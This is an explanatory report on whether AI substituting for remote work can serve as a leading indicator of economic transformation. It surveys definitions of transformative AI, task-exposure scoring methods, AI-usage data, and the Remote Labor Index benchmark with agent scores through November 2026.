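# Remote-work substitution by AI as a leading indicator of economic transformation

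## What the indicator measures and what it is meant to predict

Remote-work substitution occurs when an AI system does computer-based work that an employer or client would otherwise have paid a person to do. Researchers measure it in several ways, such as grading AI systems' work on real freelance projects and searching hiring and pay records for signs that demand for human workers has fallen. These measurements might serve as a leading indicator of an economic change as large as the industrial revolution, meaning that they would move reliably before the change happened. In 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek helped organize a statement warning that AI could bring an even larger change in far less time (Forbes, 2026). Growth statistics would record such a change only once it had begun, so an earlier sign would be useful.

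### Helping a worker and replacing one

A job is made up of tasks, which are single activities such as drafting a contract. Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and a network connection, wherever they are. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work through many steps without a person directing each one.

*How close is AI to taking my job*, from the research group Epoch AI, breaks one such job, its writer's own, into tasks. These included building an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to the website. With the models of late 2025, the web page worked but was full of factual errors, and the article was so poor that the writer would rather have started again. Newer models may do better. The tasks also illustrate the difference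 between augmentation and substitution, on which the indicator depends. If the AI builds the web page and the writer corrects it, that is augmentation, because AI is helping a person who still does, directs or checks the work. But if Epoch AI used to pay a freelance developer for such pages and now stops, the same web page is substitution for the developer, who has lost a client.

Surveys of AI users can miss substitution because their respondents are the workers AI helped rather than those it may have replaced. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked about substitution directly in a survey of 1,106 employed US adults. One in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026). This is substitution of tasks, and the result doesn't establish whether any coworker lost hours or pay.

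Replacing whole jobs is a further step. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) opens with the payments company Block, whose co-founder Jack Dorsey announced a cut from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools had reduced the number of workers it needed. If that account is right, AI replaced some of Block's workers while augmenting the rest. But this is the employer's own explanation, and companies that cut staff have reasons to prefer a flattering one.

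### What would count as a transformation

The term "transformative AI" owes its currency largely to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The first is deliberately rough: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is more detailed, and any one of three developments would satisfy it:

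- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself.

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change Karnofsky meant. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which usually describes something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war.

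Economists have tended to define economic transformation by a numerical threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets it at total factor productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that increases in labor and capital do not explain. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set a much higher threshold for what they call explosive growth, at about 30 percent a year in global GDP, or ten times the historical rate. Their figure is reported in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American think tank AEI.

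These definitions differ in whether they measure AI's capabilities or its economic results, as well as in the size of the change they require. Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages concerns what AI can do, so a system could pass it in a laboratory before any firm had replaced anyone. Substitution would then follow the event it was supposed to predict. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a stricter capability test, which requires machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans. Substitution can come first only if the event is defined by its results. The argument for defining it that way is that nobody can list in advance all the tasks that matter. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes this position and looks to productivity growth.

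The gap between the two kinds of event could be long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, separates capability, deployment and societal transformation, and stresses that they may arrive at different times. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, so neither date deserves much trust, but wording alone cannot explain a 69-year difference.

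Even automating all remote work might not meet Karnofsky's wage test, which requires more than half of total wages. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated that jobs people can do from home pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Erdil also assumed that US labor income is 60 percent of GDP and that the US economy is a quarter of the world's, which implies total world wages of roughly $64 trillion. Remote work would then account for a little under a third of world wages.

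Growth definitions raise a different difficulty because they depend on speed as well as size. A tenfold rise in world output would surely count as a transformation in Karnofsky's first sense, but it works out to about 26 percent growth a year over ten years, just short of the 30 percent mark, and less than 5 percent a year over fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that a large increase can take so long that growth never becomes explosive. Some people also expect a catastrophe that growth figures would never register. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who mainly expects growth of 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, an indicator designed to predict growth would give no warning of this.

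### Why remote work

Remote work became the indicator partly because AI can do it without robots. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett observed that AI had advanced quickly in language and vision while general-purpose robotics lagged, and that a robot able to clean an ordinary suburban house still seemed years away. If robotics continues to lag, AI will take over a large share of office work before it takes over much physical work, so the first signs of broad automation should appear in office work.

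Software is also easy to copy. Training a second accountant takes as long as training the first, but a company with one competent AI accountant can run as many copies as its computing power allows. Barnett considers a scenario in which data centers host tens of billions of digital remote workers, increasing the total number of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Erdil expects the first AI systems able to do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, far fewer than in Barnett's scenario, or billions on efficient open models.

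One practical reason to track remote work is that its product is usually a file, so a client can compare an AI's work with a professional's. In April 2025, Erdil correctly complained that no benchmark captured AI's ability to automate remote work. By October, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Teichmann and colleagues, 2025) had provided one, which tests agents on whole projects from many sectors.

Work that can be done remotely can't necessarily be automated, though *Comment on Barnett (2025)* notes that Barnett assumes the two categories largely overlap. For example, a therapist can hold a session by video, but the client may still want a human therapist.

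The popular version of the idea comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argued that chatbots already had much of the raw ability that office jobs require. But they knew nothing about the company they were working for, could think usefully only for the equivalent of minutes when real projects take weeks, and could not operate a computer as a person does. An AI system without these limits would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company, learn its ways like any new hire, exchange messages with colleagues, and spend weeks finishing a project alone.

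Aschenbrenner argued that weaker AI systems are awkward to use because a firm must rebuild its procedures around them. The drop-in worker would require little of that, since firms already know how to take on a remote employee. It could therefore arrive before firms had finished adapting to earlier systems, and the economic value of AI would jump, an effect he compared to a sonic boom. In that case, measured substitution would stay low for years and then leap, leaving little lead time between the signal and the event. The argument is a conjecture about how firms behave, and it assumes that unfamiliar procedures are the main obstacle. A more capable agent would not resolve a firm's concerns about legal liability or confidential data.

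### What makes a leading indicator good

Economists have been choosing leading indicators since the 1930s, when Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research looked for statistics that turned before recessions and recoveries. In 1938 they described the ideal series, which would have at least 50 years of history and a constant lead of three months or, preferably, six. It would move smoothly, in swings large enough to recognize, and be tied closely enough to business in general to justify confidence that the pattern would last. In *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, Moore and Shiskin (1967) turned this ideal into six scores of up to 100 points each. Two scores measure how well a series matched past cycles and how consistent its timing was. The other four cover economic significance, sound data collection, smoothness and prompt publication.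 Moore and Shiskin judged that a series published five or six months late would be of little use, however good it was otherwise.

The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* acknowledges that no single economic series passes every test for an indicator. Its publisher, the Conference Board, is the business research group that produces the main US index of leading indicators. That index combines ten series, yet its lead before downturns has ranged from eight to twenty months.

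The handbook also shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed recessions. Under an old rule of thumb, three consecutive monthly falls in the index signal a coming recession. Between 1959 and 2000, thirteen such runs occurred outside recessions, and four of them were not followed by a recession within a year. Requiring four consecutive falls removes two of these false alarms but catches only three of the six recessions, two of them just as they began.

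Even long-established leading indicators have given false recession signals this decade. In December 2022, the Conference Board projected that a US recession would begin around the end of that year or early in 2023, in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022). It withdrew the signal in February 2024, after its Leading Economic Index had fallen for 23 months in a row, according to CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession*. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on US government debt, which some analysts thought was a nearly infallible predictor, also signaled a recession in October 2022. The economy was still expanding two years later, according to *Why Yield Curve's 'Infallible' Recession Signal Failed This Time* (2024).

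Those indicators could be tested against many past recessions, but transformation by AI has no past case, so nobody can score how well an indicator of it matches history or how consistently it leads. Sarma and colleagues find the same gap throughout the forecasting of advanced AI, where no forecast has yet come due that could be used to calibrate the rest. That leaves economic significance, meaning a good reason to expect the signal to precede the event. Moore and Shiskin thought this indispensable, but they also doubted any series whose theoretical role lacked support from the historical record.

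They partly made up for short records by checking them against longer, related ones. Their figures for unemployment among married men covered only two business-cycle peaks and gave an average lead of 15 months. Total unemployment, which had a much longer record, suggested that the lead was real but closer to four months. Anyone judging remote-work substitution can similarly break the path from substitution to economic transformation into steps and test each against whatever evidence exists for it.

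### The five links

1. Capability: agents can complete remote work to a standard that a paying client would accept.
2. Adoption: firms and clients give agents that work in practice, at a price worth paying.
3. Substitution: people lose paid work as a result, or firms never hire them for it.
4. Output: the economy produces more, because the agents add to what people make or because the displaced workers do something else of value.
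5. Growth: output keeps rising fast enough, for long enough, to meet whichever definition of transformation is in use.

Each step can happen without leading to the next. Agents may pass every test and go unused. Firms may use them heavily and keep all their staff, or cut staff and produce only as much as before, at lower cost. The steps can also appear out of order. An employer may lay people off in anticipation of agents that do not yet work, so that substitution appears to come before capability.

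AI could also transform the economy while most office workers keep their jobs. In Karnofsky's first route, AI that does the work of scientists could set off the transition. An indicator built only on freelance projects and payrolls would not detect this. Sarma and colleagues therefore regard the automation of AI research itself as the most relevant indicator of sudden gains in capability, and advise governments to follow several imperfect signals at once. They want planners to reconsider their assumptions about how much time they have when concrete triggers are met, such as agents finishing software projects that last several weeks.

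## Counting the work that is remote and the work AI could do

Measuring the share of work that AI has taken over requires a total. Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the best-known count of remote work, estimated early in the COVID-19 pandemic how much of the US economy could continue under social distancing. Other researchers have since counted tasks rather than jobs, tasks that AI could speed up, or tasks for which people already use AI. Their totals differ so much that the choice of total can change the measured share more than a year of progress in AI would.

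### Jobs and tasks that people can do from home

Dingel and Neiman used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes almost 1,000 occupations, partly through surveys of people who work in them. They ruled out any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions. For example, they excluded an occupation if its workers used email less than once a month on average, if most of them worked outdoors every day, or if inspecting equipment, structures or materials was very important to the job. They counted the remaining occupations as ones that people can do entirely from home. These accounted for 37 percent of US jobs and, because they tend to pay more, about 46 percent of wages.

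These figures are upper limits, since the conditions exclude only jobs that clearly need a person on site. For example, 98 percent of the 8.8 million US teachers count as able to work from home, which made sense when many schools were teaching remotely. Reclassifying teachers would lower the total by about six percentage points. The share of jobs that can be done remotely tends to be lower in poorer countries than in the United States, and Dingel and Neiman put it below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey.

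Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI counted tasks rather than jobs. He had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O\*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote, close to Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent of jobs. But only 18 percent of occupations had all of their three most important tasks labeled remote, and only 13 percent had all of their top five.

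The remote share of tasks can differ from the remote share of jobs because most jobs mix remote and in-person work. Suppose an economy has three jobs of three tasks each. If one job is wholly remote and the other two are wholly in person, a third of both tasks and jobs are remote. If each job has one remote task, a third of the tasks are still remote, but no job is wholly remote. Barnett's results suggest that the US economy is closer to the second case than Dingel and Neiman's figure implies.

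Barnett attributes the difference to the standards the two studies applied. The pandemic temporarily changed which services people considered good enough at a distance, whereas he asked which tasks an AI agent might soon do through a computer. The units also differ, since Dingel and Neiman weighted each occupation by its number of workers, while Barnett's 13 percent is a share of occupations. He later used the 34 percent figure as the remote share of all work when estimating how much automation would raise output, but a share of tasks may not match a share of working hours or pay.

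### Scoring what AI could speed up

A task that someone can do from home may still be beyond AI. Researchers therefore estimate exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led by researchers at OpenAI. They placed each task in one of three categories:

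- E0, no exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality of the work.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, used through a chat window, would at least halve the time the task takes at the same quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

"The same quality" meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The researchers called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose a high one partly because they expected real savings to be smaller than their estimates.

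The human raters were the researchers themselves and contract workers who had experience of reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They labeled 2,087 general work activities and some of the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, and GPT-4 labeled the tasks separately. Eloundou and colleagues then turned the labels into three scores for each occupation, counting its core tasks twice as heavily as its supplemental ones:

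- α = E1, the share of tasks that the model alone could speed up.
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, which gives half weight to tasks that need further software.
- ζ = E1 + E2, the upper limit.

The study's headline result, which uses β, is that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on what software is assumed to be available. By the human ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone, but up to 49 percent did once the raters allowed for other generative models and complementary tools, many of which were still only anticipated in 2023.

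On α, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed only slightly more often than chance. They gave the same answer for 80.8 percent of tasks, but each side marked only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their answers was 0.22 for α, 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ.

The human raters also mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" is listed for both online merchants, who do it at a computer, and gambling cage workers, who hand over cash. Eloundou and colleagues warned that if jobs do not divide into separate tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

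Exposure is also a poor measure of substitution. If AI halves the time a task takes, a person still does the rest, and the study did not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them. Some exposed tasks are also not remote. The raters marked 47 to 56 percent of all tasks as exposed on ζ, well above the 34 percent classed as remote in Barnett's labeling. Different labelers may explain some of the gap, but AI can also speed up paperwork in jobs that can't be done from home, such as nursing.

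### Adding human necessity and demand

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describes how policy studies have kept using the 2023 scores long after the models behind them became obsolete. Rescoring the tasks with newer models is not an easy remedy, because the results depend on which model is used. When Yin, Vu and Persico applied the same rubric with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work.

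OpenAI's own update, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), kept the 2023 scores and sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, using two further questions. The first is whether the work needs a human for physical, legal or personal reasons. Court reporters, for example, have some of the highest exposure scores, but most jurisdictions require a person to certify the transcript. The second is how much more of the work customers would buy if AI made it cheaper. If a 10 percent price cut led them to buy 15 percent more, the extra demand could preserve jobs even as each worker produced more.

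The framework divides jobs into four groups. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. Theoretical exposure is the share of working time spent on tasks rated as exposed in the 2023 study. Realized exposure is an estimate based on ChatGPT use.

| Group | Examples | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
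| Higher automation risk | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganize | Lawyers, accountants | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Could grow with AI | Tutors, financial advisers | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | Electricians, roofers | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

The groups are more useful than a single exposure score because they separate lawyers from telemarketers. But their added inputs are estimates by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models rather than observations. Richmond describes the demand figures as the least directly observed part of the framework, and they can produce odd results. The report lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, but the shorter account gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganize, a group defined by demand that will not grow enough to absorb the productivity gains. This doubt matters because people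 use AI most heavily in software.

Richmond stresses that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. Unemployment had risen most since early 2024 in the least exposed group.

### What people already use AI for

AI companies can also see which tasks people bring to their products. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes Claude, matched more than four million Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use. *Working with AI* (2025) instead matched conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant to general work activities shared by many occupations, and separated what the user wanted to achieve from what the AI did. This distinction matters for measuring substitution because a person may ask for help with a task or hand it over entirely.

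In March 2026 Anthropic combined such records with the 2023 scores in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if the 2023 study judged it feasible for AI and Claude's work-related traffic includes enough of it. Tasks that users mostly automate get full weight, and tasks in which the person stays involved get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation by the time workers spend on them. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure based on the 2023 scores was 94 percent, but observed coverage was only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers had none.

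A task counts toward that 33 percent once Claude's use for it passes a threshold, even if most people still do the task by hand, so the figure is not the share of computing work that Claude now does. OpenAI's realized exposure has a similar limitation, because it compares a task's share of work-related ChatGPT use with its share of all working time. A task whose two shares match counts as fully realized, however little people use ChatGPT in total. If everyone used ChatGPT twice as much for the same mix of tasks, the score as first published would not change. OpenAI plans to index later readings to the first one so that they show growth.

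In Google's 2026 ATLAS study of AI use, people used AI for 21 percent of tasks in the median occupation with any AI use, and for more than 75 percent of tasks in only 3 percent of occupations. They mostly used it to assist with tasks rather than automate them.

All these measures infer the job from the task, which is unreliable. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of business users who had stated their roles, only 21.8 percent of work messages concerned tasks specific to the user's own occupation. Another 16.8 percent concerned tasks that O\*NET assigns to a different occupation, and the rest were generic, such as writing emails. When a marketing manager asks ChatGPT to write code, a task-based measure may count the request as exposure for programmers.

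Asking workers avoids this problem but introduces others. Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were usually higher than the observed exposure for their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. But the respondents were not typical workers. About 30 percent had computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of the US workforce, and only 12 percent were women.

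### One job in hours

An invented example shows how far the counts can differ for a single worker. A property insurance adjuster works 40 hours a week, and raters have labeled the adjuster's tasks as follows.

| Task | Hours | Remote | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting damaged houses | 13 | No | E0 |
| Recording measurements on site | 2 | No | E2 |
| Interviewing claimants by phone | 5 | Yes | E0 |
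| Reading policies and past claims | 8 | Yes | E1 |
| Writing reports | 6 | Yes | E1 |
| Entering data in the claims system | 3 | Yes | E2 |
| Negotiating settlements by video | 3 | Yes | E0 |

Under Dingel and Neiman's rules, the whole job counts as not remote because inspecting structures is very important to it, yet 25 of its 40 hours are remote, or 62.5 percent. The language model alone could speed up 14 hours (α = 35 percent), and tasks that need further software bring the total to 19 (ζ = 47.5 percent). Counting those tasks at half weight gives a β of 16.5 hours, or about 41 percent. Two of the 19 exposed hours are spent at the damaged house, so only 17 are both remote and exposed.

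Now suppose the adjuster has AI draft all the reports and summarize half of the policies and past claims. The adjuster has delegated work that used to take 10 hours, a quarter of the week. Checking the drafts and summaries takes 4 hours, so the adjuster saves 6 hours, or 15 percent of the week. Under Anthropic's method, if people commonly used Claude for both tasks while staying involved in the work, all 14 hours of reading and writing would count at half weight, giving 7 hours, or 17.5 percent.

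Nobody has lost a job at this point. An insurer with 20 such adjusters would save 120 hours a week, equal to three full-time jobs. It could hire three fewer people, shorten everyone's hours or have each claim examined more thoroughly. Making claims cheaper to handle does not produce many more of them, so new claims are unlikely to fill much of the saved time. That makes fewer hires plausible, but an exposure score does not show which option the insurer will choose.

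### How well the scores predict use and employment

Exposure scores weakly predict who uses AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compared an error-corrected exposure score with workers' reports of AI use in a 2024 survey. Across 333 occupations, the rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The score had no significant relationship with later employment once the analysis excluded the pandemic years, when high-exposure jobs grew as professional work moved online.

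Anthropic checked its measure against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected job growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship. This is only modest support for the measure, because the projections are also forecasts. Anthropic notes that the Bureau's past projections added little beyond what extending existing trends would have predicted.

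Part of the relationship also reflects who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026) pointed out in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer Claude conversations but 3.4 percent of US employment, while food preparation workers account for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of employment. When they reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, the link with projected job growth shrank by 45 percent.

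Yin and Ogut then estimated how exposure relates to employment, changing only the source of the conversations. Replacing consumer Claude data with data from Claude's business customers reversed the sign of the result. They concluded that usage data are a better measure of augmentation among current users than of substitution across the workforce. Like surveys of AI users, usage data can miss the people whom AI has replaced.

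Combining usage with a theoretical score also makes it harder to test one against the other. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that the hybrid is not independent evidence of adoption, because the theoretical score is part of it.

Different scores for which tasks AI could do agree mainly that it cannot do physical ones. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rated tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 β scores across all tasks, but only about 0.4 with physical tasks excluded. The two sets of scores therefore agree much less about which computer-based tasks AI can do, and a remote-work indicator depends on distinguishing among those tasks.

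Combining exposure scores may help. Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro in which no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination explained 29.8 percent of the variation between occupations. Lund and colleagues also describe work by Dominski and Lee, who built an index that accounts for newer models and found lower employment in more exposed occupations. The case against exposure scores is therefore strongest for a single score that is not updated as models change.

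Even a good ranking of jobs by exposure does not show when substitution will happen. Dingel and Neiman's method builds on an earlier attempt by the economist Alan Blinder to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, many of them because workers could deliver the results over a network. Anthropic notes that a prominent study of this kind judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable, yet a decade later most of them still had healthy employment growth. Employers mostly did not switch to the cheaper remote workers who were available. AI may be a much cheaper and more convenient substitute than a foreign office, but the exposure scores do not measure cost or convenience.

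Robots offer a longer record. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that jobs more exposed to robots had larger falls in employment and wages over the past 50 years, so exposure did indicate which jobs would be affected. Robots can now perform three-quarters of physical tasks, at least in limited settings, but they are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

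A fixed exposure score cannot be a leading indicator, because a leading indicator has to change before the event it predicts. Usage measures change, but a price cut or a new product can move them without any change in what AI can do. Exposure scores are still useful for choosing which occupations to watch and which less exposed ones to compare them with. To learn when substitution might begin, researchers have to give agents the work and see whether a client would accept the result.

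## Testing agents on whole freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that professionals have already completed, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the agents' work. Mazeika and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety or the data company Scale AI, published it in October 2025. The best agent at that time completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. In November 2026 the best score reached 41.3 percent.

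An exposure score depends on how someone interprets a task description, but a freelance project has a brief, a price and a finished product. Scale AI chose freelance work because it shows most clearly what agents can do on their own.

### Choosing the projects

The index contains 240 projects with a combined price of about $144,000. The professionals who did them reported a median of 11.5 hours per project. The mean was higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few projects were very long, up to 450 hours. Prices followed the same pattern, with a median of $200 and a mean of $633. The largest categories include video and animation, 3D modeling, graphic design, game development, architecture and audio production.

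Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a standard test. They hired 358 freelancers from the remaining categories and bought examples of their past work, paying $41 on average. A smaller number of projects came from elsewhere, mostly from professionals whose work the researchers found online. The researchers checked that each brief was complete, that the professional's work satisfied it and that judges could open the files. This left 240 projects in 23 categories. Scale Labs, which runs the judging, has released ten of them and keeps the remaining 230 private, which helps keep them out of AI training data.

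Some exclusions probably make the index harder than freelance work as a whole. The researchers left out content writing, business writing and advertising copy because AI could already do many such projects, so they would have revealed little about further progress. Other exclusions probably make the index easier. The researchers dropped customer service because it requires contact with the client, and project management because it requires a team. They also dropped search engine optimization, which aims to raise a website's position in search results, because nobody can judge the work on delivery. Bookkeeping and virtual assistance met the criteria, but the final set has no projects in either.

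The index probably also has too little software work. Mazeika and colleagues show that its mix of projects is closer to Upwork's than the mix in earlier benchmarks, but they compare it with Upwork's list of categories, in which rare kinds of work count as much as common ones. They acknowledge that the actual jobs on Upwork are more concentrated in software, where agents do comparatively well.

### One project from brief to verdict

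In one project, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom and a furniture layout for the whole apartment. The designer received a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs and some extra measurements. The client asked for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, and six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, although the scanned plan was metric. The designer also had to deliver the 3D model used to make the images and a clean digital tracing of the scanned plan. For one chosen layout, the client wanted separate plans of the lighting, the electrical outlets, the toilet installation and the floor finishes.

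An agent receives the same brief and files, a list of file formats that the judges can open, and an instruction not to ask any questions. When it has finished, a judge reads the brief, looks through the professional's files and then the agent's, and chooses one of three ratings:

1. The agent's work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
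3. A reasonable client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

Judges rate the work as a whole because, in trials, some designs met every item on a checklist but fell below professional standards. If the professional left out something minor, the agent is allowed to leave it out too. Judges have about 20 minutes per project and can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. The majority view of three judges decides the result.

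*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, shows what three newer models produced for the apartment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator. GPT-5.5's accompanying 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but a client would not have accepted its work as finished either.

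In the original study, judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed, and two judges who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reexamined every success, and two of them judged 50 randomly chosen projects again and found none that the judges had wrongly failed. But with a sample of 50, they could only conclude that such errors affected no more than 5.8 percent of projects, which is more than twice the best agent's score.

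### Four ways to score an agent

The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that completes nine-tenths of the apartment project scores zero for it.

To detect progress even when agents fail, judges also compare two agents' work on the same project and decide which is closer to acceptable. The researchers convert these choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. They set human professionals at 1,000 and scale the scores so that the higher scorer's odds of winning a comparison are 10^(gap/400) to 1, where the gap is the difference between the two scores. In October 2025, scores ranged from 411 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, an agent from Butterfly Effect. With that gap, judges would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64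 percent of the time, even though both agents failed nearly every project.

Another measure adds up the prices of the projects that an agent completes successfully. Those Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total for all projects. That percentage is about half its automation rate.

The last measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set of projects:

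autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful cost for each project ÷ sum of the human prices)

Suppose three projects cost $1,000, $200 and $100, and an agent completes only the $200 one, for $5. The automation rate is 33 percent. The three projects cost $1,105 in total instead of $1,300, so autoflation is 15 percent. The formula uses the cost of the cheapest successful agent for each project, so a new agent can raise autoflation by succeeding where all the others fail. The formula leaves out the time a client spends finding out which agent has succeeded.

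### Scores since October 2025

The table combines results from Mazeika and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety with later ones from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model of that name. Anthropic released the model on November 9, 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column gives the number of projects for each percentage.

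| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
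| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some accounts give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent, which corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges had assessed only those 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that those 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8 percent, which matches 38 successes out of 240. Anthropic has since restored access to the model, so judges probably assessed the remaining 22 projects and passed three of them.

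With only 240 projects, chance has a noticeable effect on the scores. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share p of n projects is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5.2, where p is 0.413 and n is 240, the margin is 6.2 percentage points, giving a range of about 35 to 47.5 percent. Only one project separates Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, so their order means little. The same caution applies to The Decoder's observation that progress does not neatly follow release dates. Its example, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 1.25 percent, below much older systems, but that score represents three projects, compared with five for the older Grok 4.

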